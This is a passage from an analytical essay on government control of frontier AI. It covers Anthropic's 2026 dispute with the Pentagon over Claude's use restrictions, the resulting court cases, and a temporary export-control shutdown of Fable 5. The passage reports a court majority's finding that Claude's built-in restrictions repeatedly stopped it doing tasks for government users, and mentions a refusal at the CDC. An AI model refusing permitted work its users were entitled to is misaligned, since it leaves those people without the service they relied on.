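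Suppose V is 1 and P is 10 for a public release, while both are 5 for use inside the government. Suppose also that the program has a model with a 30% risk of being unsafe. Under the rule, officials will test the model before releasing it to the public, because 30% is above the 11% limit for immediate release. But they will give it to government agencies at once, because the limit there is 56%.

Both of the opening arguments could therefore be right. Having no commercial rivals or sales mainly delays public release, while competition with a foreign power mainly speeds up use by the armed forces, intelligence agencies and the program's own researchers. Use by the researchers may matter most, because a model that helps build its successor increases the country's lead without anyone outside the program knowing the model exists.

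Such a program might look cautious to the public, who would see a new model every two years instead of every few months and might not know that soldiers were already using a model two generations ahead.

### What the Pentagon wanted from Anthropic

US defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn, the Pentagon told Anthropic to let the department and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. These facts come from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

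Amodei told officials that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare, given the harm a mistake could cause. Anthropic also thought AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law had not anticipated.

On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept the Pentagon's terms. He called the company's concerns "understandable" but said that other suppliers "would never hold any veto power over" the department. If Anthropic refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, meaning a supplier that might sabotage or manipulate the technology it provides. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. The judge later noted that Hegseth was threatening to treat the same company as both a danger to national security and essential to it.

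Anthropic refused on February 26. The next day, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology. Hegseth made the formal determination on March 3, and on March 6 the Pentagon ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of Trump's order. The terms it published allowed all lawful uses. Under these terms, the system would not independently direct autonomous weapons where law or Pentagon policy required human control, so the Pentagon could loosen part of that limit by changing its own policy. A few days later, after criticism, OpenAI added wording against domestic surveillance, and Altman admitted that the rushed deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy".

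### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in two courts because the government had relied on two different laws. On August 27, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for criticizing the government. CBS News' *Judge rules Trump administration illegally punished AI firm Anthropic* reports that the judge permanently barred the administration from enforcing rules meant to cut the company off from the federal government.

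A month later, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit appeals court voted two to one to uphold the Pentagon's decision to exclude Claude from its own supply chain. The majority reasoned that the restrictions Anthropic builds into Claude had stopped it from doing tasks for government users more than once. Anthropic and the Pentagon had also disagreed about whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an overseas military operation. The majority thought this left the Pentagon unsure that Claude would work when needed.

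The district judge had taken a milder view of one such refusal, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The agency had been using the standard commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic had worked with the government to fix the problem. The judge also found that the limits on the Pentagon were purely contractual, because Anthropic had no technical way to enforce them.

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to agree.

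The government had narrowed the ban in the meantime. Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”* reports that the government's lawyers said Pentagon contractors could still use Claude for other work.

### Did Anthropic's veto work?

Anthropic's veto kept the Pentagon from getting Claude without the two restrictions. But the Pentagon could turn to OpenAI the same day, so the veto did more to change who supplied the military than to keep AI out of its systems. Competition between companies weakened the second approval that Bostrom values. If there had been only one company at the frontier, the Pentagon would have had no alternative supplier, but it would also have had more reason to use the Defense Production Act.

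According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, Anthropic gave the court evidence that refusing the Pentagon might also cost it contracts worth hundreds of millions of dollars or even billions. Other companies may consider that potential loss when the Pentagon asks them to drop a restriction.

If the government had owned Claude, no company could have refused. Employees might have objected or resigned, but Hegseth could have replaced them. The dispute is therefore fairly good evidence that a state program would put fewer limits on military use than at least one private company did.

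It is weaker evidence that the Pentagon wanted to use AI recklessly, because officials may have cared mainly about who makes the decision. MeriTalk quotes the acting attorney general, Todd Blanche, as saying that military authority belongs to the president and the Pentagon, "not a tech company". A government can insist on that and still decide not to build autonomous weapons. The phrase "all lawful uses" also leaves existing laws in place, including those on surveillance.

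The district judge's findings make the episode harder to generalize from, because they suggest that officials wanted to make an example of a critic. Another administration might have bought from another company without punishing Anthropic. The dispute was also about permitted uses, so it provides little evidence of how long a state program would test a model before using it.

### Why Fable 5 disappeared for 18 days

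*Government Order Shuts Down Fable 5 Despite Anthropic's Objections* (Montti, 2026) reports that Anthropic had suspended Fable 5 by June 13, 2026, four days after releasing it, because of the export-control order against foreign users. The company disputed the security concerns behind the order.

The government's reasons are harder to establish. *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that on June 14 a senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in handling vulnerabilities in Fable 5. The official was anonymous, and the administration was already fighting Anthropic in court.

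The Commerce Department lifted the controls on June 30 after reviewing the national security concerns (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Access began returning the next day, according to *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (Stanciuc, 2026). But *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* (Zafar, 2026) reports that the department never explained why it had imposed the controls.

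Officials may have found a serious flaw, wanted to keep a model with strong hacking skills away from foreign governments, or wanted to pressure a company they distrusted. The public evidence doesn't rule out any of these.

Whatever its motive, the government removed a frontier model from the market within days, which no lawsuit or customer complaint has done. The same month, it also got OpenAI to delay the full launch of GPT-5.6. Officials who can control releases will therefore sometimes slow them, even when doing so hurts American companies.

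The same government still wanted to use Anthropic's most capable models. In August, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California noted that officials were discussing work with Anthropic on its Mythos model "in an array of sensitive contexts". This fits the pattern of restricting public access to a model while seeking it for government use.

But the Fable 5 order is poor evidence of a general preference for caution. It targeted foreigners, and Americans lost access only because Anthropic could not separate the two groups. Three months later, Trump rejected a broader slowdown because he feared China would catch up.

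The government gave up very little by blocking Fable 5, because Anthropic lost the sales. If the government had owned the model, it would have lost the revenue itself, and officials would have had to admit that their own program had released a model too soon.
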